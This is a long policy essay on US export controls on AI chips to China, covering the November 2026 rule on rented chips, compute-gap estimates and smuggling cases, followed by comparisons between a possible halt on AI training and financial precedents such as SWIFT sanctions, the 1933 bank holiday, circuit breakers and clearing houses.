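US export controls have helped leave Chinese AI developers with a fraction of the compute that American developers have, yet their best models have trailed the best American ones by only months. This is largely because effective compute at the frontier grows so fast that a developer with a seventh of the leader's chips is less than ten months behind. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, used smuggled chips and trained on the output of American models. A November 2026 US rule could cut off much of the renting if the government enforces it.

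### Chips, tools and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. The US also claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) controlled exports of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some of the tools used to make the chips. It also restricted the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the US had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).

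The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the H100 but had about the same arithmetic speed for AI. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023, when BIS replaced the test of data exchange speed with one based on performance density, a chip's speed relative to its area. The new rules also covered more chipmaking tools and extended licence requirements to 43 countries through which chips might reach China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

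Later rules covered the parts and factories China would need to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the export controls. In January 2025, BIS told chip factories to check more carefully whose designs they were making. By then, Huawei had obtained more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC through intermediaries, according to a 2025 estimate by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

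The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rules, with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but enough memory to run models well. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product, and that officials hoped to keep China reliant on American chips.

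In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would also allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) moved applications for the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Conditions included independent testing and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. But by November 2026 Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the H200, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

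### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule against this on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. The rule applies to chips in any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of chip speed. It also covers access by companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

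A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would also exceed it. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to perform as much computation as the training run behind DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule adds linked sites together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by renting at several of them.

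A chip seller must find out who rents from its customers and who owns those renters. If a data centre refuses to answer, the rule presumes the seller knows about a violation. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, since an owner needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold.

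To limit diversion, the rule also requires sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US and the seller reports the shipment. Foreign chip factories now have fewer ways to clear a Chinese company's design without a licence.

The text does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts chips used only to recommend products or content, and a company might try to use those chips for other work.

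Its legal basis is uncertain too. BIS previously advised that selling computing time was a service outside its rules. It now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, including one that uses more than half of a foreign data centre's compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law.

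### China's share of compute

The controls clearly reduced the flow of new chips to China. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted countries had accounted for 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. After the US tightened the controls that year, China's share fell to a mid-single-digit percentage within a quarter.

Estimates of the stock depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 excludes rented and smuggled chips. It comes to about a million H100e, a fourteenth of what the five hyperscalers owned. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares all compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is, with the compute installed in the US. By that measure, the US would have six or seven times as much compute as Chinese firms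 in 2027 if enforcement isn't tightened.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. They made up a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e, which is about as much as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. This implies that China had some 3.6 million H100e suitable for frontier training, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of one million unless China's supply grew very quickly in 2026 or Epoch AI missed many chips. In April, before it changed its model, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of all China's compute.

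China's share is also small because Chinese companies spend less. Alibaba, one of the country's largest buyers of AI equipment, had capital expenditure of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a 60% rise. That is about $30 billion a year, whereas the whole AI industry was approaching $1 trillion. Export controls cause some of this difference, since a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to build data centres for them. Nobody has a good estimate of how much compute China would have had without the controls.

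### Why a sevenfold gap gives a lag of months

Epoch AI compared the dates on which Chinese and American models reached the same score on its capabilities index. From 2023 to 2025, the Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The growth rates used earlier for OpenAI explain how this can coexist with a large compute gap. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a follower with the same methods and a seventh of the compute has what the leader had

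ln 7 / ln 12 ≈ 0.78 years, or about nine months, earlier.

Even a 12-fold gap gives a calculated lag of only a year. The calculation assumes that the gap between leading developers is as large as the gap between countries, and that the follower learns about new methods immediately. If the follower learned more slowly, the lag would be longer. Still, the calculated lag is close to the observed seven months, so the small observed lag does not show that the controls failed.

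A follower can also put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which would reduce a sevenfold gap in research compute to a threefold gap in the final run. The follower then runs fewer experiments, so it depends more on methods that others have already tested.

The release date of the best model is also a poor measure of how many people can use it. A developer with few chips may train a strong model and then struggle to serve it to customers or run it for its own research. The controls may therefore have reduced how much Chinese companies can use their models more than they reduced the models' quality.

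### Stockpiles, efficiency and distillation

Stockpiles helped at first, because Chinese companies could keep using the H800s they had bought before sales were banned in October 2023. But the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a company had stopped buying chips in October 2023, its share of that compute would have fallen to one thirty-sixth of its original size three years later. Stockpiled chips can therefore explain a good Chinese model in 2024 much better than one in 2026.

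DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, published in December 2024, is the best-known evidence for efficiency. The final training run took 2.79 million H800 chip-hours, while Meta reported 30.8 million H100 chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model earlier that year. DeepSeek estimated that the run cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It later said the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

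These figures leave out the company's earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek's final run used 12% to 23% of its research and development compute budget, as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, the budget would have been about $25 million to $45 million. That is still small by American standards. However, DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia had sold legally under the 2022 rule, so V3 is better evidence that the rule was weak than that a developer can get around a strict one. DeepSeek also published its methods, so developers with more chips can use them too, and efficiency gains reduce a follower's lag only if the leader is slower to adopt them.

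Distillation, in which a developer trains its model to imitate the output of a more capable one, narrows the lag more directly. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation comes from a competitor, and even if it is accurate, nobody knows how much the Chinese models gained. A follower can use distillation to catch up without repeating all of the leader's experiments, but it cannot easily get ahead that way.

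Rented chips probably did more than any of these to limit the compute gap itself. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could get these chips, the generation after the H100, only by renting or smuggling them.

The controls also take time to have an effect. A model released in late 2026 relies mostly on chips its developer obtained a year or more earlier, so the November rule should affect models in 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models.

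### How chips reached Chinese companies

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they relied on indirect evidence, including press reports of large deals. If the chips were as fast as H100s, the median would add about a seventh to the roughly one million H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners, and the low estimate would add about 1%.

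Legal shipments are better documented. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reports that the New York Times used thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts to trace exports by Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The computers served ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100e. The Blackwell computers probably provided more than that, because newer chips give more compute per dollar.

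Aivres belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US put on its Entity List in 2023. Companies on this list generally cannot receive American technology without a licence, but the list did not name Aivres. In 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended these restrictions to companies that listed firms own. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule until November 2026 because of trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

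Renting computing power to Chinese companies can be hard to distinguish from smuggling chips into China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. US officials suspect it of also sending advanced Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and that Malaysia has opened its own inquiry.

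The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case, according to a joint statement by the two departments in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and then delayed a listing for months. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after it began to investigate.

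The case also led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*. Nvidia has set up a board committee on export controls and is recruiting a chief compliance officer, and the board's investigation continues, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

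### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group compares two paths for American policy. On the transactional path, the US lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US hyperscalers. On the strict path, it enforces the rules on renting and smuggling, and withdraws H200 licences. The strict path doubles the 2027 compute gap from 6x to 12x. By 2030, the result on either path depends heavily on how many chips China can make.

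The table shows each gap as a lag, calculated as above. The lags are rough because they assume that growth rates stay the same until 2030 and that both countries have equally good methods.

| Path and year | US lead in compute | Lag if only compute grows (4× a year) | Lag with algorithmic progress (12× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7x | 17 months | 9 months |
| Transactional, 2030, low Chinese chip output | 5x | 14 months | 8 months |
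| Transactional, 2030, high Chinese chip output | 3x | 10 months | 5 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12x | 22 months | 12 months |
| Strict, 2030, low Chinese chip output | 17x | 25 months | 14 months |
| Strict, 2030, high Chinese chip output | 5x | 14 months | 8 months |

Doubling the gap in 2027 would set Chinese developers back about six months if only compute grows, or a little over three if methods also keep improving. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule alone also adds six months to the compute lead. That looks somewhat high if the rule only removes a third of China's frontier-usable compute. That loss would set a developer back three and a half months if its compute grows fourfold a year, or about five months if it grows 2.5-fold. A six-month effect is more plausible if the rule also stops rented capacity from growing.

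Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent middle course between the two paths, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep the US from committing to either. ChinaTalk also doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed.

### Do controls hasten Chinese self-reliance?

Critics, including Huang, argue that the controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips and end American influence over them. Some companies appear to be making this switch. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, predicted that the move to domestic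 chips would become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software worked well together.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already committed to self-reliance and would pursue it whatever the US sold. China adopted its main industrial plan for advanced technology in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls. Rhodium says Beijing tries to do without American chips even when it can buy them, and expects it to keep doing so under inconsistent American policy. On this view, selling more chips would help Chinese developers now without making them more dependent on American chips later.

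Wanting domestic chips more also does not give China the means to make them. In late 2025, Huawei was selling about 132,000 H100e a quarter. At that rate, it would need more than two years to replace the 1.2 million H100e that Chinese companies rent for frontier work. It could take less time, because Huawei's output is probably growing and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. But all of them need memory and chipmaking tools, which the US and its allies also restrict.

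Controls on finished chips therefore promote Chinese self-reliance by guaranteeing local manufacturers a market, while controls on tools and memory hinder it by limiting how much those manufacturers can produce. The tool controls need cooperation from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, which has other important toolmakers. US senators have proposed a law to make both countries match American restrictions, which suggests that Dutch and Japanese rules still leave gaps.

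By Rhodium's estimates, strict enforcement widens the 2030 gap from 5x on the transactional path to 17x if Chinese output stays low on both paths. But if strict enforcement causes Chinese output to take off, the gap is still 5x, and the US would have gained a larger lead for a few years but nothing by 2030. That is the best case for the critics, and it requires the controls to account for most of the difference between low and high output. The limits on tools and memory make this unlikely, although neither side has measured the effect.

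### Resistance from sellers and trade negotiators

American chip companies have opposed rules that would reduce their sales or raise their costs. Huang's lobbying helped Nvidia win back permission to sell the H20. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require chip security features that would help prevent diversion. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible. The objection has some merit, since on-chip location checks have not faced determined attackers at scale, but the association's members would also bear the cost of the requirement.

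Governments have their own reasons to hold back on export controls. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce. The US also set aside the Affiliates Rule in 2025 for the sake of trade talks. Countries that host data centres benefit from the rental business, although Malaysia says it will not let companies use its territory to evade controls.

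A pause that relied on the same chokepoints would meet stronger resistance than the export controls have, because it would threaten sales everywhere. China was at most about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre market before the controls tightened in 2023. A halt to deliveries would affect that whole market, as well as TSMC, the memory makers and every company that had borrowed to build data centres.

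### Denying chips to a rival and stopping together

Export controls are the closest any government has come to restraining frontier AI through chokepoints, but their aim is to make China's models arrive later than America's. A mutual halt would have to keep both countries from training any model above the limit. A nine-month lag would be a good result for export controls but a failure for a halt, because the dangerous model would still arrive.

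A halt can therefore tolerate far less leakage than a US lead can. The US kept a large lead even while China rented about a fifth of its compute. But if a halt limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips that Chinese companies rent for frontier work could complete about 40 prohibited runs in 100 days.

The controls also leave American developers free to train as fast as they can. Some advocates of slowing down support the controls because they think the US can slow down only if China does too. If American companies instead use a longer lead to keep racing each other, the most powerful models will arrive just as soon.

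A mutual halt would also change China's incentives. Under a one-sided restriction, every chip China smuggles or makes reduces its disadvantage, so it has good reason to do both. Under a mutual halt, it would get proof that American developers had stopped. It might still cheat, but it would risk prompting them to resume. A halt could also offer access to chips as a reward, as Belfield's proposal does. That offer would be less attractive if China could do without American chips, or if it expected the US to reverse its policy as it did over the H20 and H200.

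Distillation would matter less under a mutual halt. If American developers stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese developers could still copy the existing ones. They would need to run their own experiments to go further, and those take compute that inspectors could look for.

The November rule has still created some of the checks that a halt would need. Data centres in many countries must now find out who rents their chips and who owns those renters. The rule's threshold of 758 H100s is far below the size of a frontier cluster, but 47 times the MIRI treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters. To use the same checks for a halt, governments would have to apply them to both American and Chinese customers, starting with data centres inside the United States.

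## What does centralised finance show about efficiency, fragility and the power to halt?

Governments have cut selected banks off from the main international payment network within weeks, and in March 1933 the US government closed every bank in the country overnight. Both measures took effect quickly because a payment can't be made without a working network. A chip needs only electricity and its owner's consent to run, so these cases are a good guide to cutting off rented compute but a poor guide to stopping developers that own their chips.

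Finance can be compared with concentrated AI compute because it also runs through a few hubs. Linking 11,000 banks in pairs would take about 60 million connections, while linking each of them to one hub takes 11,000. The hub saves money, but a fault there affects every bank, and whoever controls it can refuse service. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with banks that must check their customers. In 2023 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for a "Geotechnology Stability Board" for AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board that coordinates the world's financial regulators.

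### How a hub becomes a weapon

In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why global networks tend to centralise and what states can do with them. New members join the network that most others already use, which makes it more valuable and attracts still more members. The hub is then hard to displace, because a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Companies build such networks to save money, but a state with power over the hub can use it in two ways.

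Farrell and Newman call surveillance through a hub the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one guard could watch everybody. The state collects information about its adversaries from the traffic that passes through it. They call exclusion the "chokepoint effect", in which the state denies an adversary use of the hub.

A state needs legal or physical control over the hub, as well as laws and institutions that let it act. The United States had both in finance, so it could watch and exclude. On the internet it mostly just watched. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic passes through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. But American governments had committed themselves to leaving online companies largely alone, and seldom ordered them to cut anybody off.

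Farrell and Newman already counted cloud providers among the hubs in 2019. The US has jurisdiction over all five hyperscalers, but its legal authority to act is less certain. For example, it is disputed whether the Commerce Department may regulate rented chips. Surveillance would probably come first here too, because providers already hold usage records and could hand them over without interrupting anyone's work.

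The theory fits chip making less well. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. AI chips have few suppliers, so a state can block their sale. But this is more like an arms embargo than expulsion from a payment system, because a delivered chip no longer depends on the seller's network.

### SWIFT, the dollar and Iran

Banks send each other payment instructions mainly through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that does not hold the money itself. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

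SWIFT resisted becoming an instrument of government. In 1992 it refused to give its records to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, arguing that it was like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a complete copy of them in Virginia.

On 30 January 2012, United Against Nuclear Iran, an American campaign group, wrote to SWIFT to complain that Iranian banks were using it. Three days later a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the European Union prohibited financial messaging services to Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, less than seven weeks after the letter. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could easily have done this alone, because SWIFT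 was based in Europe and the EU was unlikely to act without American pressure.

The dollar gives the United States a hub of its own. When a Turkish company pays a Chinese one in dollars, the money usually passes between accounts at banks in New York, so American law applies even if neither company does business in the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in penalties for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A foreign bank that risks such a fine, or the loss of its New York accounts, will often drop a sanctioned customer without further orders.

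Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to losing access to SWIFT, because the EU stopped buying Iranian oil in the same year that Iran was cut off, and the US threatened other buyers with penalties. Iran's negotiators made reconnection a priority, and the 2015 nuclear agreement restored access.

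When the United States left that agreement in 2018, the EU opposed cutting Iran off again. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks anyway, under the threat of American sanctions. France, Germany and Britain set up their own channel for trade with Iran, called INSTEX, in 2019. European companies had more to lose in the American market than they could gain in Iran, and INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

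The exclusion became less effective over time, though. By most estimates, Iran's oil exports dropped below half a million barrels a day in 2020 and recovered to about 1.5 million by 2024. Nearly all of this oil went to China, often through small refiners and banks that had little American business to lose.

A developer that rents its chips, unlike one that owns them, is in much the same position as an Iranian bank was in 2012, since the provider can cut it off the same day. Jurisdiction is divided for compute as it was for finance, but over chipmaking equipment. The United States needed the EU to act against SWIFT, and it needs the Netherlands to act against ASML's customers. The 2018 case suggests that a dominant state can sometimes override an ally's objections. But the United States did so by threatening a private company, and it could not threaten China's chip makers in the same way,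 because they already do without much American business.

### Russian banks and alternatives to SWIFT

Russia was a harder target than Iran. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March and added Sberbank, the country's largest, and two others in June. Western governments also froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. But they left Gazprombank connected, because European countries used it to pay for gas.

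The first effects were severe. The rouble lost over a third of its value within weeks, and the central bank doubled its interest rate to 20% and restricted transfers abroad. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by 1% to 2% and grew in 2023. High energy prices brought in foreign money, and importers shifted to suppliers and banks in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Exclusion from SWIFT made payments slower and more expensive but did not stop them, because banks can send payment instructions by other means.

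In December 2023 the US threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Turkish and Chinese banks soon began to delay or refuse Russian payments, even though their own governments had imposed no such rule. Control over access to dollars therefore seems to have been a stronger lever than control over payment messaging, because a bank could more easily find another way to send messages than replace its access to dollars.

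China had started to build an alternative before this. Its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), launched in 2015, settles payments in yuan. It handled about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 and 175 trillion in 2024. The 2024 figure is almost $100 billion per working day, about a twentieth of the roughly $1.8 trillion handled by CHIPS, the main private clearing system for large dollar payments. Many banks also still use SWIFT to send their instructions to CIPS.

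CIPS was technically simple to build, but a new member gains little until others join, because most of the world's trade partners prefer dollars. A Chinese alternative to ASML or TSMC would benefit a single Chinese chip buyer immediately, even if no one else switched, but chipmaking machines are extremely hard to make. Exclusion from chip making therefore takes effect more slowly than exclusion from payments and is probably harder to get around.

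### Closing every bank in March 1933

Sanctions stop only selected banks. The closest financial precedent for stopping every bank is the American bank holiday of 1933. At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, 36 hours after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt suspended all banking. Banks could not pay out deposits, make loans, exchange currency or send credit abroad, as Jabaily recounts in *Bank Holiday of 1933*. The order was to last four days, but Roosevelt extended it, and the first banks reopened on 13 March.

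A partial halt had made the crisis worse. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to prevent a large Detroit bank from failing. Depositors elsewhere concluded that their own banks might close next and withdrew their money. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) shows that the cash people held rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. By Roosevelt's inauguration on 4 March, every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. A national closure did not spread panic in this way because no open banks remained for depositors to run to, as Dighe points out in *Saving Private Capitalism*.

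New York's leading bankers had opposed even a state closure, saying they "would rather stay open and take their beating". They gave in on 3 March, as failures mounted, on condition that the record showed they had not asked to close. Each bank had feared that closing would damage its reputation, but this mattered much less once all of them had to close.

The government reopened banks in stages. Officials put sound banks in class A, weak ones that might recover in class B and hopeless ones in class C. Class A banks reopened first in the twelve cities with Federal Reserve Banks, then in other cities with clearing houses, and then in smaller places. Within days, banks with about 90% of the country's deposits were open. But 4,215 banks were still closed on 12 April, and according to Jabaily, about 4,000 never reopened.

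Depositors queued to put their money back, and by the end of March they had returned two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn since early February. Share prices rose by 15% on the day the stock exchange reopened. Silber attributes this mainly to the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March, which let the Federal Reserve issue new currency backed by banks' ordinary assets instead of gold. Roosevelt also promised the Reserve Banks that he would ask Congress to cover their losses. Together these measures in effect guaranteed every deposit in a reopened bank. Silber argues that only the "financially naive" could have believed that officials had examined thousands of banks in a week.

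Dighe replies that many depositors may well have been naive. The public did not know how poor the examiners' information was, and even the *Wall Street Journal* did not question the review. In his account, people needed to believe their bank was solvent, and extra currency alone would not have persuaded them. The two explanations are hard to separate because Roosevelt announced the review and the new currency in the same radio address.

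The difference matters if a government wants to reopen data centres after a halt. If Dighe is right, a hurried inspection can restore trust when the public wants to be reassured. But rival states would be far more suspicious than those depositors, and would want an inspection that could detect a hidden training run. If Silber is right, reopening would be harder still. The Federal Reserve could act as lender of last resort, meaning it could lend to sound banks when nobody else would. Because it could create as much money as depositors demanded, they had no reason to run. No institution can create chips on demand, or give a developer back the lead it lost during the halt.

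Roosevelt also had authority over every bank he closed. His order relied on a 1917 wartime law that his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had doubted would survive a court challenge, and Congress approved it retroactively three days later. An American president could try a similar order for data centres in the United States. It might reach all five American frontier developers, but it would have no force over data centres in China. Developers there might see it as a warning to finish what they were doing before their own government followed, much as depositors in Ohio saw Michigan's bank holiday.

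Duration is another difference. People got through a week without banks because shops extended credit and railways carried stranded travellers, and nobody expected the closure to last a year. A pause in training would have to last months to allow much safety research, although ordinary users would notice it less if existing models kept running.

### Circuit breakers and the rush before a halt

Stock exchanges halt trading under rules known in advance. American exchanges adopted these rules, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% in a day. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The aim is to give traders time to gather information instead of selling in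 a panic.

But a trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. Traders cannot sell during the halt, no matter what news arrives, so shares become riskier to hold as prices near the threshold. Some investors sell early, which pushes prices closer to the threshold and gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model of this process and compared its predictions with S&P 500 futures trading between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The swings also grew faster nearer the threshold. This is good evidence that markets become less stable near a halt, but weaker evidence that the rule is the cause, because a 6% fall usually follows very bad news, which would unsettle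 traders even without the rule.

China offers a cleaner example because it introduced a tight rule suddenly. In January 2016 it set the first threshold for halting trading at a 5% fall. The market hit it on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities abolished the rule. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market.

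Evidence from the United States is more favourable. Circuit breakers there halted trading four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before those halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that run the circuit breakers, so it is not neutral. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports wider price swings immediately after reopening but more buying of the hardest-hit shares. Neither result is conclusive, because there were only four halts to study, all in the same fortnight.

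A halt on training could cause the same kind of rush. Suppose states agreed to stop all frontier training once any developer's model passed a test of dangerous ability. A developer that expected a rival's model to pass soon would want to finish its own training run first, because the halt would freeze its position. It might start earlier, skip checks or buy chips it did not yet need. This incentive could be stronger than a trader's, since the halt would last for months rather than minutes.

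Developers are slower than traders, however, so the length of notice matters a great deal. With 90 days' notice, a developer with 200,000 H100s could start and finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the halt. It could do very little in three days, except perhaps finish a run that was already nearly complete. Roosevelt gave no notice, but a treaty between states would be hard to negotiate in secret, so developers would probably know about it in advance. Negotiators might therefore need an interim limit that applied from the start of the talks.

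Chen, the finance professor who led the research on the magnet effect, recommends that regulators look for direct signs that a market has stopped working rather than rely on price alone. A compute limit, like a price threshold, is only a rough guide to the danger. A test for dangerous abilities would measure the danger more directly, but a developer could manipulate it more easily, for example by delaying it.

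### How a clearing house reduces exposure, and when it adds to it

Financial hubs can also make the system safer. Banks trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. A bank's exposure is what it would lose if the firms that owe it money on these contracts failed. A clearing house stands between the two sides of each contract, so each bank deals only with the clearing house.

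Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million, B owes C $10 million and C owes A $10 million. Each bank could lose up to $10 million if its debtor defaults. If all three contracts go through a clearing house, each bank owes the clearing house $10 million and is owed $10 million by it, so the debts cancel out. This is called netting.

Clearing only some contracts can instead increase banks' exposure to losses from default. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million on credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, and B owes A $10 million on interest-rate contracts. The debts cancel without a clearing house. If only the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, B has a $10 million claim on the clearing house and A has a $10 million claim on B. The banks' total exposure rises from zero to $20 million.

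Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out which effect is larger. In the simplest version of their model, *N* dealers trade *K* classes of derivatives with each other. Exposures in each class are independent and of similar size. Sending one class to a clearing house reduces the average exposure only if

*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* − 1)).

This takes at least seven dealers with two classes and at least fifteen with four. A clearing house becomes more useful as dealers are added because it can cancel debts among all of them, but extra classes reduce that benefit because each pair of dealers can already cancel a lot between themselves.

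The table shows this calculation for 12 dealers and four classes. Independent gains and losses partly cancel, so exposure to one counterparty grows only with the square root of the number of positions netted together.

| Arrangement | Average exposure per dealer | Compared with no clearing |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing house | 11 × √4 = 22.0 | 100% |
| One class cleared | 11 × √3 + √11 = 22.4 | 102% |
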